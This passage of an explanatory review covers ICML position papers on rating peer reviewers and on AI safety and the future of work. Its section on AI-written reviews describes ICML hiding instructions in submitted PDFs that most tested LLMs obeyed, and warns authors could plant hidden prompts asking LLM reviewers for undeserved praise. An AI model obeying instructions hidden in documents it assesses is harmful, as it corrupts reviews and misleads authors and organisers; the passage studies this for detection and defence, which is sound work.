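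Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether length affects ratings. They padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. The padded versions scored 4.29 and the originals 3.73. The raters were reviewers and area chairs who had not worked on those papers, so authors might react differently. Still, the result supports the length limit that Kim, Lee and Lee want for the first part.

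### What authors cannot judge from the first part

Authors rate a review without seeing its criticism, so they can't judge much of what makes it good or bad. Zhong (2026) argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, another ICML position paper, that a review's quality depends largely on whether the weaknesses it lists are sound and well supported. A reviewer could summarise a paper accurately, ask polite questions, earn a high rating, and then reject the paper with nothing more than "needs more experiments". Zhong reports that Kim, Lee and Lee acknowledged on OpenReview that their mechanism cannot deal with poor negative reviews, which Zhong thinks are most authors' main complaint. This is the proposal's most serious weakness, because the mechanism can reduce the bias only by withholding evidence that authors need for a fair rating.

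Reviewers might also become too kind. Authors would rate a review before seeing its score, so a generous score would not earn the reviewer a better rating, but flattering remarks about the paper's strengths might. Kim, Lee and Lee reply that describing strengths well requires understanding the paper, and that authors would mark down empty praise. They propose exempting reviewers from being rated when a paper has little to praise. The finding on padding makes it doubtful that raters reliably punish empty text. Jaeho Kim later told AIhub that there was "strong potential for gaming" and that the team was looking for solutions.

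Something similar has already happened at NeurIPS without authors rating reviews. The 2025 chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores to end long exchanges with authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

Another objection is that people will refuse to review if authors rate their reviews. Kim, Lee and Lee concede that recruitment could be harder at first, but expect the rewards to make up for it. They recommend running a pilot at a workshop or small track first, which would also test that expectation.

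### Badges and the impact score

The rewards are meant to make reviewing count in a researcher's career. Reviewers in the top 10% and top 30%, judged partly by authors' ratings, would receive digital badges on their OpenReview and Google Scholar profiles. Conferences could consult the badges when choosing area chairs. An activity record would show how much each person had reviewed.

Kim, Lee and Lee also propose a reviewer impact score modelled on the h-index, a common measure of a researcher's influence. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. The new score would apply the same formula to the papers someone has reviewed. If those papers went on to receive 50, 12, 5, 3 and 0 citations, the reviewer would score 3.

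Such a score would favour people who review many papers and those who review in popular fields. A reviewer who finds a fatal error would get no credit for it if the paper is never published. The authors hope that the score will motivate reviewers to identify good research, but they do not say whether it would depend on the reviewer's recommendation. If it didn't, a reviewer who recommended rejecting a famous paper would get as much credit as one who defended it. If it counted only papers the reviewer had recommended, recommending more of them could never lower the score, so reviewers would have a reason to be lenient.

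Citations are also a poor test of reviewers' judgement. For seven years, Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, and they found almost no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and citations. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, report a correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers. They suggest that the accepted papers' scores were too close together to reveal much of a relationship. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking future successes, which is the skill the impact score would mainly reward.

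### Reception and a rival proposal

Asia Business Daily's *UNIST Wins Top Paper Award at Leading AI Conference* reported that this was the first paper from Korea to win a top paper award at ICML. Jaeho Kim told the newspaper that Open Philanthropy, an international charity, had suggested a collaboration. Co-author Yunseok Lee said the method could also work in medicine, biology and chemistry.

Other researchers have cited the paper as an example of reform, and Zhong has offered the most detailed alternative. Zhong shares the aims of feedback and rewards but dismisses badges as "vanity perks". In Zhong's scheme, reviewers earn points they can spend at any participating conference. They might earn 1 point for a review and 2 for an emergency review, and lose 5 for skipping an assignment. They might spend 50 points on an additional expert reviewer for a disputed paper, or 100 on free registration.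 Authors might put down a 10-point deposit with each submission and lose it if the paper were clearly not ready, which would address the growth in submissions that Kim, Lee and Lee considered intractable. The values are illustrative, and Zhong has no trial data either.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rejoinder* that recognition systems can encourage reviewers to pursue speed or public reputation instead of quality. They recommend starting with low-stakes uses and introducing them at random or in stages, so that organisers can see how people respond.

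### What conferences changed in 2025 and 2026

Conferences have moved towards rewards and penalties, but they have mostly asked area chairs to judge reviews. ICML told its 2026 area chairs to rate the reviewers of their papers. This avoids the problem that Goldberg and colleagues found among authors, since area chairs' ratings were not strongly linked to how favourable a review was. Area chairs can also read the whole review. But they are busy, and they too gave padded reviews higher ratings.

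In 2026, ICML asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers. The organisers flagged any paper whose ranking differed greatly from its review scores, so that an area chair could look more closely. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) presents this as a way to identify low-quality reviews. Authors don't rate individual reviewers, which leaves less room for retaliation. However, *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) points out that authors could learn to manipulate their rankings over several years, and that the method doesn't help someone with only one paper.

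Reviewers have been offered more tangible rewards than badges. In 2026, ICML offered free registration to the top 25% of its reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* announced more recognition for great reviewers at language-technology conferences and a chance to win free virtual attendance.

Penalties have spread faster. In 2025 CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because a co-author had been a "highly irresponsible" reviewer. NeurIPS followed with 11 cases of gross negligence that year, and allowed chairs to withhold reviews from authors whose own reviews were late. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the 2026 organisers could reject every paper by a reviewer who missed deadlines or submitted poor reviews. Zhong considers rejection too blunt for ordinary bad reviewing,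 and the small numbers at CVPR and NeurIPS support that view.

Kim, Lee and Lee say CVPR's policy is independent of their proposal. ACL Rolling Review credits CVPR's experience for its own incentives, and the NeurIPS chairs say their penalties are in line with CVPR's.

### Reviews written by AI

ICML caught many more people for using LLMs. Its 2026 ban on LLMs covered only some reviewers, none of whom had strongly preferred to use them. The rest could use LLMs to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers hid an instruction in every PDF for LLMs to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had a chance of less than one in ten billion of being picked.

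Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban broke it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the detection method catches only careless users and was publicly known for most of the review period.

Hidden phrases are much better evidence that an LLM wrote a review than the comparison Kim, Lee and Lee suggest. Two competent reviews of the same paper will often make the same points, and a reviewer who uses an LLM only to polish the wording may sound like one who let it write everything. Kim, Lee and Lee would require authors to justify their flags and area chairs to check them, but neither safeguard makes resemblance reliable evidence.

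They also wrote that LLM reviews were superficial and lacked technical depth, but they relied on studies from 2024, which are weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI tool commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). Many reviewers evidently found the comments useful, though this does not show that an LLM could have written a better review on its own. In 2026 NeurIPS set up a more direct test of AI assistance by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without an LLM. Area chairs were to assess the reviews without knowing which had been written with an LLM's help.

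Evidence from 2026 better supports another weakness that Kim, Lee and Lee mention, which is that authors could manipulate LLM reviewers with hidden instructions. ICML's own method depended on LLMs following such instructions, and shortly before the deadline, most of the models its organisers tested did so more than 80% of the time. ICML's instruction asked for two harmless phrases, which is easier to obey than a request for undeserved praise, but a conference that let LLMs review papers unsupervised would have to guard against both kinds of request.

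If LLM reviews become as thorough as human ones, authors will find them even harder to recognise, and a deterrent that relies on spotting them will weaken. Jaeho Kim told AIhub that LLMs would eventually surpass human reviewers, and asked why humans should still review after that. But *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

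## The 2025 winner on AI safety and the future of work

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty argue that AI safety, the research and policy aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, should address how AI is changing work. In their view, safety researchers concentrate on filtering harmful content, preventing manipulation and averting catastrophes, and neglect people who lose their income or their say over how they work. AI can cause this harm without an attacker or a malfunction. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still make a translator's skills worthless by translating well.

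### Six risks

Hazra and colleagues describe six risks:

- Technical debt is the future cost of shortcuts taken in software today. Companies that rush AI into use leave problems for others to fix.
- Hasty automation displaces workers before they have time to adapt.
- Shared prosperity declines if the gains from AI go to a few people while others lose jobs or wages.
- Access to AI is uneven, so some countries may bear its costs without enjoying its benefits.
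- Learning suffers when students and researchers hand over the tasks that would have taught them something.
- Copyright fails to protect writers, artists and musicians when companies train models on their work without permission or payment.

The paper uses consumption smoothing, the theory that people keep their spending steady by saving when they earn more and drawing on those savings when they earn less, to explain why disruption at work can do lasting harm. A hypothetical illustrator who expects to earn $45,000 a year for 30 years, followed by 15 years of retirement, can spend $30,000 every year, ignoring interest. If AI reduces her pay to $30,000 after ten years and it recovers two years later, she can still spend about $29,100 a year for the rest of her life. If it never recovers, she can spend only about $21,400. The damage depends mainly on how soon she finds equally well-paid work.

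Two other ideas concern the companies. Rent-seeking means using power or political influence to capture wealth without creating any. Extractive institutions, a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, let a small group take wealth that others produce. Hazra and colleagues compare the closed-source approach of the large AI companies to rent-seeking. Lobbying for weaker copyright rules, as Google did in 2025, is close to a textbook case of it. Keeping a model secret fits less well, because a company that has built a useful product has created something, and secrecy is a common way to recover the cost.

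### What they recommend

They see some logic in slowing AI down but worry that development would move elsewhere. Their recommendations are meant to help society adapt:

1. Governments should expand unemployment insurance, social safety nets and retraining.
2. Researchers should favour open AI, with public training data and public weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).
3. People should be able to find out whether a text came from a person, an AI system or both. Schools and conferences should learn what current AI detectors can do.
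4. Governments should require AI companies to watermark what their models produce, meaning to embed a hidden signal that software can detect.
5. Governments should make companies disclose their training data and pay royalties to creators.
6. Workers and AI makers should both lobby for policies that protect work, so that large companies don't write the rules alone. The Writers Guild of America, which has negotiated over AI in scriptwriting, is one model.

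The argument for compulsory watermarks is that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. For example, two companies might each earn 3 if both use watermarks and 2 if neither does. If only one does, customers who dislike the watermark switch to its rival, so it earns 1 and the rival earns 4. Whatever the rival does, a company earns more without a watermark (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore leave it out and earn 2. A law requiring both to use watermarks would raise each company's earnings to 3.

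Such a law would be hard to combine with open weights, because anyone who runs an open model can switch off the watermark or retrain the model. Hazra and colleagues write that text from a finetuned model is impossible to detect, and that finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on millions of words or word fragments cost less than $50. Open weights could also make automation cheaper for every employer, which would increase the need for the worker support in their first recommendation.

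Royalties are meant to address the cost of bargaining. A company that wanted permission for every text in its training data would have to negotiate with millions of people, so it may find using the texts anyway cheaper, even if it has to pay after losing in court. Collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many creators, would reduce that cost. The authors point to a scheme for dividing the money based on the Shapley value, which pays each contributor the average value they add across all the orders in which contributors could join. Suppose a model is worth 60 when trained on Ann's books, 40 when trained on Ben's, and 80 when trained on both. Ann adds 60 if she comes first and 40 if she comes second, so she receives 50. Ben adds 40 if he comes first and 20 if he comes second, so he receives 30.

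With millions of authors, nobody can test every combination, so a real scheme would have to estimate these values. The paper treats HarperCollins's one-time offer of $2,500 per book as unfair, but one book among millions may add so little to a model that a Shapley payment would be even smaller.

### Evidence from freelancers and students

Some of the clearest evidence that AI has reduced demand for workers comes from an online freelancing platform. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to jobs less exposed to AI. Image-generating tools reduced postings for image creation jobs by 17%.

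In their 2024 working paper, they used an algorithm to group nearly 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 by the skills employers asked for. For comparison they used data entry, audio services and video services. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group, which removes the effect of a slump across the whole platform. The average logarithm of weekly postings per country fell by 0.49 for writing and by 0.13 across the three comparison categories. The gap of 0.36 corresponds to a fall of about 30%, which matches their estimate for writing. They estimated falls of 21% for software and web development and 10% for engineering. Postings fell more in categories that people more often searched for together with "ChatGPT" on Google, which makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the decline.

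The method assumes that these categories would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Data entry is a questionable benchmark, since software can do much of it. If AI reduced those postings too, the true effect on writing was larger than the estimate. A slump in technology hiring would make the estimated effect on coding too large.

Fewer postings also don't necessarily mean lower income. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, though freelancers faced more competition for them. Average pay may have risen only because the simplest jobs disappeared.

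Ordinary employment is likely to change more slowly. As Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains, employment contracts are rigid and usually combine tasks that AI can do with others that it cannot. While a client can stop posting small editing jobs overnight, a company that automates the emails taking up a third of an office manager's time still needs the manager for the remaining work.

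The best evidence on learning comes from an experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave nearly a thousand high school students access to OpenAI's GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Some used an ordinary chat interface, and others used a tutoring version with instructions designed to protect learning. Grades on the practice problems rose by 48% with the chat interface and by 127% with the tutoring version. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the chat interface did 17% worse than students who had never had access. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

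The experiment supports the claim that AI can impair learning, but it also shows that the tool's design matters a great deal. The education recommendations focus on detecting AI-written text, which would do little for a student who uses AI privately to practise.

### The citation of a disowned study

Hazra and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, to argue that leading scientists benefit from AI because they can recognise its promising suggestions, while others waste effort on false leads. Toner-Rodgers claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents with an AI tool, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025).

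On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists named in the study's acknowledgements, added that nobody should rely on its findings. Both are also prominent in the prizewinning paper's bibliography. The paper's arXiv version from July 2025, two months later, still cites the study. The proceedings version is also 14 pages long and probably cites it too.

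Little of the paper's argument depends on the study. It supports one passage about scientific research, in the discussion of the risk to learning, and none of the six recommendations relies on it. But the paper's warning that these findings have implications for junior researchers and doctoral students now needs other evidence.

### Whether labour markets adapt

What happens to the illustrator in the earlier example depends on whether the economy creates new work for her. Under "Alternative Views", Hazra and colleagues acknowledge the view that it will, describing how earlier technologies created new industries, and concede that their concerns about permanent displacement may be overstated. They don't reply directly in that section, but elsewhere they argue that generative AI is different because it automates complex mental tasks in many sectors.

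Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, traces the disagreement to how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how quickly new jobs will appear. History is encouraging over long periods, since 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that had not existed in 1940. It is less encouraging for particular workers, such as the hand weavers whose wages and employment fell sharply after mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century.

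The clearest warning signs so far concern young workers. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. There was no such decline among older workers or in less exposed occupations, according to Tawil.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, also found that US unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not leaving or losing jobs faster. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (2026), report something similar in France, where permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations. Contract terminations fell too, and firms that used AI intensively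 did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

Other researchers have found no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when they expected AI to be used widely enough for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. They found the same result when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

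These results can all be true. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, including many whose occupations have little exposure to AI. Graduates who cannot find programming jobs may also take other, perhaps worse, jobs and so never be counted as unemployed. The evidence indicates that exposed occupations are hiring fewer beginners, which is a real but limited problem. It does not yet indicate mass displacement, though it is a poor guide to what much more capable models will do.

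If the problem is hiring, many of the people affected may not qualify for unemployment insurance. In the US, for example, claimants normally need recent earnings, which new graduates often lack.

The effect on inequality is uncertain too. Hazra and colleagues cite research showing that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to language models. If AI lowers pay in those occupations, wages could become more equal, even while the owners of AI companies gain far more than any worker.

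### Whether work belongs within AI safety

Someone could accept all of this and still want safety researchers to prioritise preventing catastrophes. Human extinction would be irreversible, whereas a government can compensate an unemployed worker later. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, while labour economists, unions and ministries already study employment. A safety researcher who switched to labour policy might add little there and leave behind work that few others could do.

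The evidence on neglect partly supports this division of work. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to help classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the AI ethics papers. Such harms extend well beyond work, but the figures suggest that Hazra and colleagues are right about what safety researchers tend to neglect, and that AI ethics researchers are already studying it.

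Politicians do discuss AI's effect on jobs. In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, job displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. When members discussed regulation, their leading topic was copyright and the protection of creative work and media, at 36.1%. Some safety experts also consider work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites studies of wages, employment and automation.

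Hazra and colleagues reply that catastrophe and economic decline are connected. They borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive existential risks, which are single overwhelming events such as a takeover by a rogue AI system, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. They suggest that falling prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access could cause polarisation and instability, and eventually a catastrophe.

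This is possible, but each step needs evidence that they don't supply. They compare the process to the Industrial Revolution, which caused great hardship but did not end in civilisational collapse, so the comparison is a better reason to take hardship seriously than to expect catastrophe.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more specific reason to connect work with control. They argue that economies, cultures and states partly serve human interests because they need people to take part. A government needs taxpayers and officials, and a company needs staff and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could lose this leverage and formal controls such as voting could weaken, even if no AI system seizes power.

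Much depends on whether people need to be economically useful to keep political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and governments seek their support. But their societies still depend on other people's labour, so their position may not show what would happen if almost nobody's labour were needed.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour is central to AI safety, but the winning paper's remedies may be too weak. Unemployment insurance replaces lost income but doesn't restore workers' leverage, and retraining helps only while employers still need people for some work.

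### "Prioritize" or "additional"

The winning paper's title calls for safety researchers to prioritise the future of work, but in the text Hazra and colleagues take what they call a "balanced position" and highlight an "additional need" to focus on it. A researcher could meet that need by adding labour to a long list of concerns, whereas prioritising it means giving up something else. ICML required titles to state the paper's position, so readers could reasonably take the title's stronger claim as the intended one.

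The arguments support the weaker claim that some safety researchers should study labour, because the harm to workers is real and plausibly connected to larger risks. To show that labour should come first, the authors would have to compare how much harm researchers could prevent by working on each problem. Instead, they argue that people's judgements about long-term catastrophe can be biased and poorly founded. Employment forecasts are also highly uncertain, so this doubt doesn't favour either subject.

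A separate forum essay, *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, attempts the missing comparison. It argues that a 50% chance of 50 million deaths from economic disruption deserves at least as much attention as a 0.5% chance of 5 billion deaths later. The expected number of deaths is 25 million in both cases. The probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out how much a researcher could do about either risk. It also ignores future generations, the main concern of many people who put catastrophe first. Still, it shows what an argument for priority would need to include.

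### Reception

Hazra and colleagues presented the paper on 15 July 2025 in an ICML session on AI regulation and safety. Named researchers have since published little direct criticism or endorsement of it. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, a 2026 ICML position paper, makes the related argument that machine learning researchers should treat forecasting AI's effects on work as a technical problem of their own, and not only as a social or ethical question.
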